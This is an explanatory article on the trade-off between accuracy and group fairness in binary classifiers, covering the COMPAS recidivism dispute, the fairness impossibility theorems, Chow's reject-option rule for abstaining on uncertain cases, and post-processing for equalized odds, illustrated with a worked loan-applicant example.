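# The trade-off between accuracy and group fairness in binary classification, and abstention as a way to soften it

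## The COMPAS dispute of 2016 and the measures of fairness in it

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, usually by estimating a probability and comparing it with a cut-off. Banks use binary classifiers to predict who will repay a loan, and courts use them to predict who will commit another crime. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether a classifier works equally well for different groups, such as men and women or black and white defendants, and have proposed several standards for this. When the outcome is more common in one group than in another, the standards conflict, and adjusting a classifier to meet one usually makes it less accurate. Since 2018 some researchers have tried to soften this trade-off by letting the classifier abstain from deciding some cases, which then go to a person or a second procedure.

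Much of this work goes back to a 2016 dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool the company Northpointe developed to score American defendants on how likely they are to reoffend.

### ProPublica's analysis and the replies

In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation, *Machine Bias*, arguing that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores that Broward County, Florida, had recorded in 2013 and 2014, kept only the people scored before trial, and searched public records to see who reoffended. They counted a defendant as reoffending if he or she was arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is labelled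 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated medium and high together as "higher risk", because Northpointe had written in its guide that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of the black defendants had a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of the black defendants had a low score, compared with 48% of the white ones. The mistakes therefore tended to be too harsh on black defendants and too lenient on white ones.

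Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique. *Response to ProPublica*, from equivant, the company that now sells the tool, rejects the finding of racial bias outright. Northpointe mainly argued that a higher-risk score was right about equally often in both groups. Of the defendants who received one, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Northpointe also argued that any unbiased scoring rule would produce such unequal error rates for two groups with different distributions of scores.

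The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reached Northpointe's conclusion using a different method. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, they compared the reoffending rates of white and black defendants within each band of scores. In the low band 29% of white and 35% of black defendants reoffended, in the medium band 53% and 56%, and in the high band 73% and 75%. A given score meant roughly the same thing for both groups, which is the usual standard for an unbiased test in education and psychology.

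They also objected that ProPublica had merged three risk bands into two. This objection is weaker, because the disparity remains in their own figures when the other cut-off is used. If only the high band counts as a prediction of reoffending, the false alarm rate among people who did not reoffend falls to 14% for black defendants and 5% for white ones. The gap is smaller in percentage points, but the ratio rises from about two to about three, as ProPublica also pointed out in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found an imbalance across the whole range of cut-offs.

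### The measures, from one table

Every rate in this dispute comes from the same kind of table, which compares what people did with what the classifier predicted. "Positive" means the outcome the classifier is meant to detect, good or bad, which for COMPAS is reoffending.

| | Positive decision | Negative decision |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | True positives (TP) | False negatives (FN) |
| Truly negative | False positives (FP) | True negatives (TN) |

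The table below defines the basic measures, where N is the number of people in a group. The last two columns show their values for ProPublica's counts, with medium and high scores treated as positive decisions.

| Measure | Formula | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | N | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / N | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share of positive decisions | (TP + FP) / N | 58.8% | 34.8% |
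| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | 65.0% | 71.2% |
| Risk (error rate) | (FP + FN) / N | 36.2% | 33.0% |

In the theory of classifiers, risk is the probability that a decision is wrong. This sense of the word is unrelated to the "high risk" label in COMPAS.

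FPR and FNR are calculated along the rows of the two-by-two table, and measure how often the classifier was wrong about people who did the same thing. PPV and NPV are calculated down the columns, and measure how often each decision was right. ProPublica compared the error rates and found gaps of 21 and 20 percentage points. Northpointe compared the predictive values, where the gaps are 4 and 6 points. Both were right, even though they were describing the same people and the same scores. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and still be biased from a defendant's. A judge has the score and wants to know how far to trust it, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason to care about the chance of being wrongly labeled.

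The two kinds of measure are easy to mix up, and ProPublica did so in its reply to Northpointe. It gave 45% as the share of "black, higher risk defendants" whom COMPAS had misclassified. But 45% is the FPR, the share of black defendants who did not reoffend but had a higher-risk score (805 of 1,795). Those 805 make up 37% of the 2,174 black defendants with a higher-risk score, and the matching figure for white defendants is 41%.

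A second mistake was ProPublica's reading of the likelihood ratio, which is the share of reoffenders with a higher-risk score divided by the FPR. The ratio measures how much a higher-risk score multiplies the odds of reoffending. It was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black defendants, which ProPublica wrongly took to mean that a white defendant with a higher-risk score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. White defendants had a lower base rate, so even with the larger ratio, 59% of those with a higher-risk score reoffended, compared with 63% of black defendants with one.

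*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that a processing error had left too many reoffenders in the two-year file, which raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes PPV and NPV but has little effect on FPR, FNR or overall accuracy, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains.

*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) uses an invented example to show why a difference in base rates changes some measures and not others. Of 1,000 women on parole, 500 fail, and the classifier has an FPR and an FNR of 40%. Its predictions of failure and of success are also each wrong 40% of the time. Among the men, 1,000 fail and 500 succeed, and the FPR and FNR are still 40%. Because a larger share of the men fail, predictions of failure are wrong only 25% of the time, and predictions of success are wrong 57% of the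 time. Theorems from 2016 and 2017 prove that, outside special cases, no score can avoid conflicts of this kind when base rates differ.

A standard of fairness between groups takes one or more of these measures and requires them to be equal:

- Demographic parity (also "statistical parity") requires that each group receive positive decisions at the same rate. COMPAS is far from it, at 59% and 35%, though Chouldechova thinks the standard hard to justify for predictions of crime and better suited to hiring or admissions.
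- Equalized odds requires the same FPR and the same FNR in each group. Chouldechova, who calls a closely related condition "error rate balance", credits the term to Hardt and colleagues. This is the standard that ProPublica in effect applied.
- Equal opportunity, from the same work by Hardt and colleagues, requires only the same FNR. It suits cases where the positive decision is a benefit, since it gives everyone who deserves the benefit the same chance of getting it.
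- Predictive parity requires the same PPV. This was Northpointe's standard.
- Calibration within groups concerns the score before anyone applies a cut-off. Let the score be a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that a person is positive. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, require that in each group a fraction *s* of the people with score *s* be truly positive.

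Chouldechova's weaker version of calibration requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups, whatever that rate is. The defenders of COMPAS could only have meant this version, since a score of 7 out of 10 is not a probability. Chouldechova found that COMPAS approximately met this condition and also met predictive parity for cut-offs of 4 or higher.

The argument continued after 2016. CUNY's teaching case *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars* lists the company's further defence of the tool in 2024.

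### The cut-off with the lowest risk

Maximizing accuracy determines where the cut-off should be, which none of these standards does. Among people whose true probability of being positive is *p*, a classifier that calls everyone positive is wrong about a fraction 1 − *p*, and one that calls everyone negative is wrong about a fraction *p*. Positive is therefore the better call when *p* is above 1/2, and the two calls are equally good at exactly 1/2. The overall risk is the average of these fractions over everybody, so making the better call at each value of *p* gives the lowest risk that any rule can reach with the same information. Statisticians call this rule the Bayes classifier. With a calibrated score, it amounts to a cut-off of 0.5 for every group.

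This assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If a false negative is *k* times as bad as a false positive, the same reasoning puts the cut-off at 1/(1 + *k*). Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. A ratio of 2.6 would put the cut-off at about 0.28, and a ratio of 15 would put it at about 0.06.

### Abstaining: Chow's rule

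The Bayes classifier makes the same decision for a person with *p* = 0.51 as for a person with *p* = 0.99, although the first decision is close to a coin toss. The idea of withholding near-even decisions is much older than the fairness debate. It comes from work on machines that read printed characters, where worn type and electrical noise made some characters hard to tell apart. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, used statistical decision theory to design a machine that could reject a character instead of naming it.

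Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1, a right one has a loss of 0, and abstaining has a loss of *d*. The value of *d* represents the time and trouble of the reviewer, the person or second process that decides the case instead. The better of the two possible decisions is wrong with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*), which is also its expected loss. Under Chow's rule, the classifier therefore decides only when min(*p*, 1 − *p*) is below *d*, and otherwise abstains. With *d* = 0.25, it gives a positive decision when *p* is above 0.75, a negative one when *p* is below 0.25, and none in between. If *d* is more than 0.5, it never abstains, because even a random guess has an expected loss of only 0.5.

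The abstention rate is the share of cases that the classifier leaves undecided, and coverage is the share that it decides. When a classifier can abstain, risk means the probability of error among the decided cases. Lowering risk means lowering coverage, and researchers plot one against the other to show this trade-off. In a set of 1,000 cases, for example, the better of the two possible decisions might have a 5% probability of error in 400 cases, 15% in 300, 30% in 200 and 45% in 100. The classifier abstains on the least certain cases first.

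| Cases decided | Coverage | Expected errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 170 | 17.0% |
| Error probability of 30% or less | 90% | 125 | 13.9% |
| Error probability of 15% or less | 70% | 65 | 9.3% |
| Error probability of 5% | 40% | 20 | 5.0% |

The area under this curve is a single score for a classifier that can abstain, and lower is better. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses this score for a medical test.

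Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that the error rate follows directly from the abstention rate. Lowering *d* from *t* to just below *t* removes exactly those cases whose probability of error is *t*, so each case removed reduces the expected number of errors by *t*. If *G*(*t*) is the share of cases with a probability of error below *t*, then coverage is *G*(*d*), and the share of all cases that the classifier gets wrong is the integral of *t* d*G*(*t*) from 0 to *d*. Dividing this share by coverage gives the risk. If the probabilities are correct, one can therefore calculate the risk without knowing the outcomes of the decided cases.

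In practice it can be hard to set a penalty for abstaining, especially when a mistake harms someone's health or liberty and a review takes staff time. An organisation may prefer to fix a tolerable risk and decide as many cases as it can. Or, if its reviewers can handle only so many cases, it may fix the coverage, which is the share of cases it decides, and make the risk as low as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the same kind of rule solves both of these problems and the one with a set penalty. The rule is to make the Bayes decision when the probability of error is below some threshold, abstain when it is above, and, if necessary, choose between the two at random when it is exactly at the threshold.

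The threshold can be higher than the tolerable risk, however, because the safe cases pull the average down. Suppose that the organisation in the example above will accept a risk of 10%. If the classifier decides only the 700 safest cases, the risk is 9.3%. It can also decide 25 of the 200 cases with a 30% probability of error, picked at random, which brings the risk to exactly 10%. The threshold is therefore 30%, three times the tolerable risk.

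All of this depends on knowing the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) separates "ambiguity rejection", where a mistake is likely, from "novelty rejection", where a case looks unlike anything in the training data. Chow's rule covers only ambiguity rejection. Papers on this subject often use "reject" or "defer" to mean "abstain".

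### A running example: two groups of loan applicants

A small invented example shows how to calculate these quantities by hand. A lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. Positive means "will repay", and a positive decision is a loan, so the false negative is the error that wrongs the applicant here. Each applicant has a score of either 0.2 or 0.8. The score is calibrated within groups, so 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 will repay in both A and B. In A, 500 people have each score. In B, 800 people have a score of 0.2 and 200 have a score of 0.8. The lender uses the cut-off with the lowest risk, 0.5, for everyone.

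| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Score 0.8: will repay (TP) | 400 | 160 |
| Score 0.8: will not repay (FP) | 100 | 40 |
| Score 0.2: will repay (FN) | 100 | 160 |
| Score 0.2: will not repay (TN) | 400 | 640 |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Share of positive decisions | 50% | 20% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| NPV | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 20% | 5.9% |
| FNR | 20% | 50% |
| Risk (error rate) | 20% | 20% |

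The lender is fair by Northpointe's standard. The score means the same thing in both groups, loans go bad equally often, and the same share of refused applicants would have defaulted. Yet half of the people in B who would have repaid get no loan, compared with a fifth of those in A, which violates equal opportunity and therefore equalized odds. The decisions also violate demographic parity. As in Broward County, the group with the higher base rate has the higher FPR and the lower FNR, and this gap can arise without any prejudice in the score.

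Chow's rule does not help this lender, because every applicant, in either group and at either score, has the same 20% probability of being misclassified. If the penalty for abstaining is above 0.2, the classifier decides every case, and if it is below 0.2, the classifier decides none. The risk-coverage curve is flat because the risk among the remaining applicants stays at 20% whichever applicants the lender sends to a reviewer based on score and group. That choice does, however, affect each group's FPR and FNR among the decided cases.

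## The impossibility theorems of 2016 and 2017, and later extensions

The lender in the example has equal predictive values in the two groups but unequal error rates, roughly as COMPAS did in Broward County. In 2016 and 2017, several teams independently proved that when base rates differ, no classifier can equalize both predictive values and error rates across groups, except in a few special cases.

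### Why equal PPV leads to unequal error rates

Chouldechova's proof rests on a single equation, which follows from the two-by-two table. Suppose a group has *N* people and a base rate of *p*. The classifier correctly calls a fraction 1 − FNR of the *pN* truly positive people positive, so TP = (1 − FNR) × *pN*. It wrongly calls a fraction FPR of the (1 − *p*)*N* truly negative people positive, so FP = FPR × (1 − *p*)*N*. Since PPV is TP/(TP + FP), the ratio FP/TP equals (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting the two counts into this ratio and solving for FPR gives:

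FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The lender's figures satisfy the equation in both groups.

| | *p*/(1 − *p*) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | Product (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Group B | 0.471 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.059 |

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both, and FPR must be proportional to *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds of being positive. If the lender cut the FNR in B to 20%, as in A, while keeping PPV at 80%, the FPR in B would be 9.4%, still less than half of the 20% in A. In Broward County, the odds of reoffending were 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white ones. With identical PPV and FNR, the FPR would therefore have been 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, compared with the actual ratio of 1.9.

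There is an exception when PPV is 100%. A lender who lends only to people certain to repay has an FPR of zero in both groups, and can also have the same FNR in both. The NPVs will still differ, because good borrowers make up a larger share of the people refused in the group with the higher base rate.

Calibration and predictive parity are also slightly different requirements. Chouldechova points out that PPV depends on how a group's scores are spread above the cut-off. If a larger share of one group's high-risk members have a 9 or a 10, that group will have a higher PPV, even when each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups. But with only two possible scores, as in the lender's case, calibration makes the PPVs equal.

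### The same conflict for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result about scores, before anyone applies a cut-off. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups;
- balance for the negative class, which means that truly negative people have the same average score in both groups;
- balance for the positive class, which means the same for truly positive people.

The balance conditions are versions of equal error rates. If the only scores are 0 and 1, the average score of truly negative people is the FPR, and the average score of truly positive people is 1 − FNR.

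Their Theorem 1.1 is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The proof starts from calibration. If 100 people have a score of 0.8, their scores add up to 80, and 80 of them are truly positive. Adding up over all the scores, the total score in a group equals its number of truly positive people, so the average score equals the base rate *p*. Let *x* be the average score of the truly negative people and *y* that of the truly positive people. Then:

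(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

For a given *p* this is a straight line in the plane of *x* and *y*. Balance requires both groups to have the same *x* and *y*, so the point (*x*, *y*) must lie on both groups' lines. Every such line passes through *x* = 0, *y* = 1, and two lines with different values of *p* meet nowhere else. At that point every truly negative person has a score of 0 and every truly positive person has a score of 1, so prediction is perfect.

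In the example, *p* is 0.5 in A, and the averages (*x*, *y*) are (0.32, 0.68). In B, *p* is 0.32 and the averages are (0.235, 0.5). Applicants in A have higher scores on average than applicants in B, both among people who will repay and among people who will default. With an imperfect calibrated score, the group with the higher base rate always has the higher average in at least one of the two classes.

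The theorem holds whether or not the score uses group membership. It holds even for someone who knows the true probabilities, so better estimates do not help. It also applies to human judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect estimate of who is a carrier must run too high or too low for at least one sex, or be higher on average for one sex among non-carriers or among carriers.

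When base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score always meets all three conditions, but it is useless for telling people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if everyone with the same recorded features must get the same score, finding out whether a more informative solution exists is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

Their Theorem 1.2 covers conditions that hold only approximately. Let ε be the tolerance, as a proportion: with ε = 0.01, average scores of 0.500 and 0.505 count as equal. If a score meets all three conditions within ε, then either the base rates differ by at most *f*(ε), or truly positive people in each group have an average score of at least 1 − *f*(ε), where:

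*f*(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

As ε shrinks to zero, so does *f*(ε), but much more slowly.

| Tolerance ε | Base rates differ by at most | Or truly positive people average at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.2 points | 0.97 |
| 1% | 10.5 points | 0.90 |
| 5% | 31.8 points | 0.68 |
| 10% | 53.7 points | 0.46 |

### Demographic parity

Demographic parity conflicts with calibration when groups have different base rates. A calibrated score's average within a group equals that group's base rate, so the groups' average scores must also differ. For yes-or-no decisions, a group's base rate equals the share of positive decisions times PPV, plus the share of negative decisions times 1 − NPV. Two groups with the same share of positive decisions, the same PPV and the same NPV must therefore have the same base rate.

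Demographic parity is compatible with equal PPV when no other criterion is required. The lender could approve only 200 of the 500 applicants in A with a score of 0.8, chosen by lot. Then 20% of each group would get loans, and 80% of the borrowers in each would repay. But 42.5% of the people refused in A would have repaid, compared with 20% in B.

The conflict with equal error rates arises because the share of positive decisions in a group, *p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)FPR, depends on the group's base rate *p*. If both groups have the same FPR and FNR, their shares differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR). If base rates are unequal, the difference is zero only when 1 − FNR = FPR, which means the classifier approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate and its decisions carry no information. With an FPR and an FNR of 20% in both groups, the lender would approve 50% of applicants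 in A and 39.2% in B.

### Combining calibration with one equal error rate

Calibration rules out both balance conditions together, but Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated score can satisfy one of them. More generally, it can give the groups the same average score among truly negative people, the same average score among truly positive people, or the same weighted sum of the two kinds of error. If base rates differ, a calibrated score that satisfies two different requirements of this kind must be perfect.

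The method is to make the score worse for the group with the lower error. For a random fraction α of that group, the classifier ignores what it knows about the person and gives the group's base rate as the score. This keeps the score calibrated and raises both kinds of error. The right fraction is

α = (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/(*e*₀ − *e*₂)

where *e*₁ is the error in the worse-served group, *e*₂ is the error in the better-served group, and *e*₀ is the error the better-served group would have if everyone in it had the base rate as their score. If *e*₁ is larger than *e*₀, there is no solution.

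Among people who will repay, the average score falls short of 1 by 0.32 in A and by 0.5 in B. Giving everyone in A a score of 0.5 would raise the shortfall in A to 0.5. So α = (0.5 − 0.32)/(0.5 − 0.32) = 1, and the lender would have to discard everything it knows about individual applicants in A. Nobody in B gains from this. The average score of people who will default rises to 0.5 in A and stays at 0.235 in B, so the gap between defaulters in the two groups roughly triples.

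Pleiss and colleagues criticize their own method because it achieves equality only by harming one group and chooses at random which people bear the harm. They prove that, if the original scores were the best available, no calibrated score can satisfy the requirement with less error, though a different method might spread the harm more evenly.

Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. For predicting income, they could equalize the average score of high earners between men and women, but this widened the gap in the average score of low earners and raised the overall error. For predicting heart disease in middle-aged and older adults, they counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. The weighted errors were already almost equal, so the change did little harm. For COMPAS, they tried to equalize the average score of people who did not reoffend, and found no solution.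 It would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving each of them the group's base rate. They conclude that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates, and that the most useful change for COMPAS would be better data or features for black defendants.

### Philosophers' objections to equal error rates

The theorems matter less if one of the conflicting standards has little to do with fairness. In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Long (2020) argues that this is true of equal false positive rates. Another philosopher, Brian Hedden, also denies that fairness requires equal error rates.

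Long argues that a decision-maker should set the cut-off according to how bad each kind of mistake is, so if mistakes are equally bad for members of both groups, the cut-off should be the same for both. Equalizing the FPR means using different cut-offs purely because the base rates differ. A judge would then detain some people and release others who are equally likely to reoffend. But a judge who relies on a miscalibrated score does treat mistakes about one group as less serious. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and a 60% chance for black defendants, and a judge detains everyone with an 8. A black defendant with that score has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20% for a white defendant.

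One of Long's examples is a teacher grading two sections of a course. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in section 2 the numbers are reversed. The teacher applies the same standard to both sections and gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in section 2, of which 4 are wrong. So 80% of the Bs are correct in each section, but 10% of the students who deserved an A in section 1 got a B, compared with 40% in section 2. A student in section 2 who wrongly got a B can complain about the mistake, but it would be odd to complain of unfairness to section 2, since the same paper would have got the same grade in either section.

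This is a good argument that unequal FPRs do not prove a procedure unfair. But Long goes too far in claiming that, with a calibrated score and a single cut-off, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher FPR. If everyone in a group has a calibrated score of 0.4, its base rate is 40%, which is higher than the 32% in the lender's group B. With a cut-off of 0.5, however, nobody in that group gets a loan, so its FPR is zero. The argument is also not a defence of COMPAS. Long notes that detention may do more harm to black defendants and their communities, which could justify different cut-offs, and that arrest records can be deeply biased.

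The gap in FPR can still matter because of its effects. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives every high-risk defendant a longer sentence and every low-risk defendant a shorter one. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by the gap in FPR times the difference between the two sentence lengths. If a high-risk label added a year, ProPublica's figures would mean about two and a half extra months, on average, for black defendants who would not reoffend. Someone can object to that result even if they think the procedure treated each person correctly.

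Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, accept that fairness does not always require equal error rates, but argue that it does not always require calibration either. They define unfairness as a kind of wrongful discrimination, which involves treating people worse because of their social group. In one of their examples, a recommendation system uses scores that mean different things for different groups, which leaves members of one group worse off on average. In another, the scores also mean different things, but the error rates are equal and neither group is worse off. On this view, one must work out who loses from a particular use of the scores before deciding which standard applies.

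### Allowing small gaps

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object to the theorems on practical grounds. People who use classifiers rarely need two rates to be exactly equal. Depending on the use, a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in FPR may be acceptable.

They first look at FPR, FNR and accuracy, which is 1 minus the risk. This version is easier than the original problem, because these three measures can be exactly equal across groups without perfect prediction. A classifier with an FPR and an FNR of 20% in both groups has a risk of 20% in both, whatever the base rates are.

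The harder version replaces accuracy with PPV. Bell and colleagues had no simple formula for this case and explored it by computer. They report that small tolerances allow many models that are nearly fair on FPR, FNR and PPV at once, even when base rates differ moderately. They also found such models in experiments on five real datasets. Limited resources, such as a fixed number of loans or interview slots, could make such models easier to find.

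Chouldechova's equation shows how this can happen. Suppose one group has a base rate of 50%, a PPV of 80%, and an FPR and FNR of 20%. A second group with a base rate of 40% could have a PPV of 76%, an FNR of 21% and an FPR of 16.6%, so that no gap is larger than 4 points. For the lender, whose base rates are 50% in A and 32% in B, a tolerance of 5 points is not enough if A has the same rates as the first group. B's PPV must then be at least 75% and its FNR at least 15%, so its FPR can be at most 13.3%, nearly 7 points below A's 20%. The experiments matter because rates that satisfy the equation may still be unattainable on a given dataset.

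All of this is consistent with Theorem 1.2, which is weak at the tolerances that interest Bell and colleagues. The base rates in Broward County differ by 12 points, and *f*(ε) exceeds that gap once the tolerance is above about 1.2%, so the theorem no longer requires good prediction. For the lender's gap of 18 points, this happens at 2.25%. Kleinberg and colleagues also measure gaps as proportional differences in average scores, while Bell and colleagues use percentage-point differences in the rates of yes-or-no decisions.

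For an exactly calibrated score, the average gap in mean scores between A and B depends on the gap in base rates and on how well the score separates people in B who will repay from those who will default. In B, the mean score of people who will repay is 0.265 higher than that of people who will default. Multiplying the 18-point gap in base rates by 1 − 0.265 gives about 13 points. This equals the average of the gaps between A and B, which are 18 points among people who will repay and 8.5 among people who will default. In general, the average is weighted, with A's base rate as the weight on the first gap. If the base rates were only 10 points apart and the score separated people in B equally well, the average gap would be about 7 points. So when base rates are close, the unavoidable gaps are small, and whether they are tolerable depends on how the decisions affect people.

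### New results in 2026

Many fairness criteria compare two groups by the average of some function of people's features. Demographic parity, for example, uses a function that is 1 when the classifier approves someone and 0 otherwise. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if the groups' features have different distributions, any classifier that meets a finite list of such criteria violates another criterion of the same kind, so no such list can establish that a classifier is fair.

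The proof represents the difference between the two distributions as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space, and each criterion as a direction in that space. The classifier meets a criterion when the vector is perpendicular to that criterion's direction. If the vector is perpendicular to every direction on the list, its own direction is a criterion that the classifier violates.

Unlike the earlier theorems, this one applies even when base rates are equal. But it depends on counting any difference between the groups' features as potential unfairness, so the violated criterion might concern something nobody would object to, such as a difference in average commuting distance. The remaining difference can also be tiny. In the COMPAS data, it was too small to measure once the two best-chosen criteria were accounted for.

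Smola and Smola also extend the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which assumes that scores are probabilities, to other scores, such as those of COMPAS. They show that if scores have the same distribution in both groups among truly positive people, and likewise among truly negative people, and each score means the same thing in both groups, then the scores must separate the two classes perfectly. They also prove an approximate version for calibrated scores, using the *m* most informative criteria for equal error rates. A calibrated score that meets all *m* criteria differs from the true outcome, 0 or 1, by at most 1/(√(*m* + 1) × the gap in base rates) on average. With the lender's gap of 0.18, it takes more than 120 criteria to bring this limit below 0.5.

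*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. In its model, each person chooses whether to comply with a rule, such as a requirement to pay a tax. Complying has a personal cost *c*, and a favourable decision is worth *r*. The probability of a favourable decision is 1 − FNR for people who comply and FPR for people who do not. A person therefore complies when *c* is at most *r*(1 − FNR − FPR), and the base rate is the share of people whose costs are that low.

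This makes it possible to equalize FPR, FNR and PPV across the groups in two steps. The institution first randomizes some decisions so that both groups have the same FPR and FNR. It then changes *r* for one or both groups until they comply at the same rate. Because the base rates and error rates are now equal, the PPVs are equal too. This is consistent with the earlier theorems, which make an exception for equal base rates.

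The drawback is that the same decision may have to be worth more to one group than to the other. In one example, the cost of complying has a mean of 0 in group X and 1 in group Y, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. If a favourable decision is worth nothing to either group (*r* = 0), half of X complies but only 16% of Y does. Raising *r* for Y to 1/(1 − FNR − FPR) increases compliance in Y to 50%. Equalising compliance at any other level requires the same difference in *r*.

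Equal rewards can be enough, but only if there is some reward at which both groups comply equally often. Penn and Patty give an example where a high enough reward brings both groups to 84% compliance. In another, the only solution is to penalize compliance, which reduces both groups to 16%. The model also applies only to behaviour that people can still change, such as compliance with tax or benefit rules, and not to a medical diagnosis or a past crime.

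In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) considers a single standard, that a subgroup should have the same risk as everyone else. Than identifies three obstacles to meeting it: limited data, limited models and the difficulty of the task itself.

The result on limited data is the least convincing. Than measures disparity as the risk outside the subgroup divided by the risk inside it, with a minimum value for the denominator. Than proves that, for any learning method, there are error-free tasks on which the expected ratio is at least 1/4, or arbitrarily close to it. But a ratio of 1 means equal risk, so this bound does not rule out equality. Than also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. This argument relies on a lower bound on the overall risk that grows with the chosen minimum. But the overall risk does not depend on that minimum, so the bound holds at its highest value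 even without a fairness requirement.

The other two results are simple and sound. Suppose the best possible rule is wrong about 30% of a subgroup and 10% of everyone else, and the subgroup is a fifth of the population. The lowest possible overall risk is then 14%. Since no rule can be wrong about less than 30% of the subgroup, equal risk requires being wrong about at least 30% of everyone else too. The same reasoning applies if 30% is only the best that a particular type of model can do, but a richer model or better features might then lower that figure.

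This obstacle does not depend on base rates. The lender's risk is 20% in both groups, so by Than's standard nothing needs correcting, even though the lender denies loans to half of the people in B who would have repaid.

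## What enforcing fairness costs in accuracy: results since 2016

The standards conflict when base rates differ, so anyone enforcing fairness has to pick one and accept some loss of accuracy. For the lender in the example, the error rate rises from 20% to between 25.6% and 29%, depending on the standard. Estimates of the loss on real data range from almost nothing to about 16 percentage points, partly because researchers measure it in different ways.

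### Adjusting decisions to reach equalized odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a method that adjusts a trained model's decisions without changing the model. To make each decision, the method needs only the person's score and group.

The method starts by plotting each group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which shows the true positive rate (1 − FNR) against the FPR for every possible cut-off. A very high cut-off gives a point near (0, 0), where nobody gets a positive decision, and a very low one gives a point near (1, 1). The classifier can also reach any point on the line between the points for two cut-offs by choosing at random between those cut-offs. Equalized odds requires all groups to be at the same point, so the classifier can only use points that every group can reach. The group whose outcomes are hardest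 to predict therefore limits the accuracy for everyone.

The lender's cut-off of 0.5 puts A at (0.2, 0.8) and B at (0.059, 0.5). The lender can move A towards (0, 0) by refusing some applicants with a score of 0.8, and move B towards (1, 1) by approving some with a score of 0.2. The two lines cross at an FPR of 5/37 (13.5%) and an FNR of 17/37 (45.9%). The lender reaches this point by approving all 200 high scorers in B, along with a random selection of about 338 of the 500 high scorers in A and about 65 of the 800 low scorers in B. The error rate rises to 26.8%. PPV stays at 80% in A but falls to 65% in B, so equalising the error rates makes the predictive values unequal.

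Equal opportunity adds fewer errors because only the FNR has to match. The lender's best option is to refuse about 188 high scorers in A and approve no one extra in B. This raises A's FNR to 50%, the same as B's, and the overall error rate to 25.6%. Refusing a high scorer in A and approving a low scorer in B each add 0.6 expected errors, but the refusal raises A's FNR by 0.16 points, while the approval lowers B's by only 0.06.

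Hardt and colleagues argue that their standards shift the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. But here the burden falls partly on applicants too. The lender loses money, and the 150 or so applicants in A who would have repaid are refused loans. A lender who wants to help B has to aim for that directly, for instance by setting a maximum FNR.

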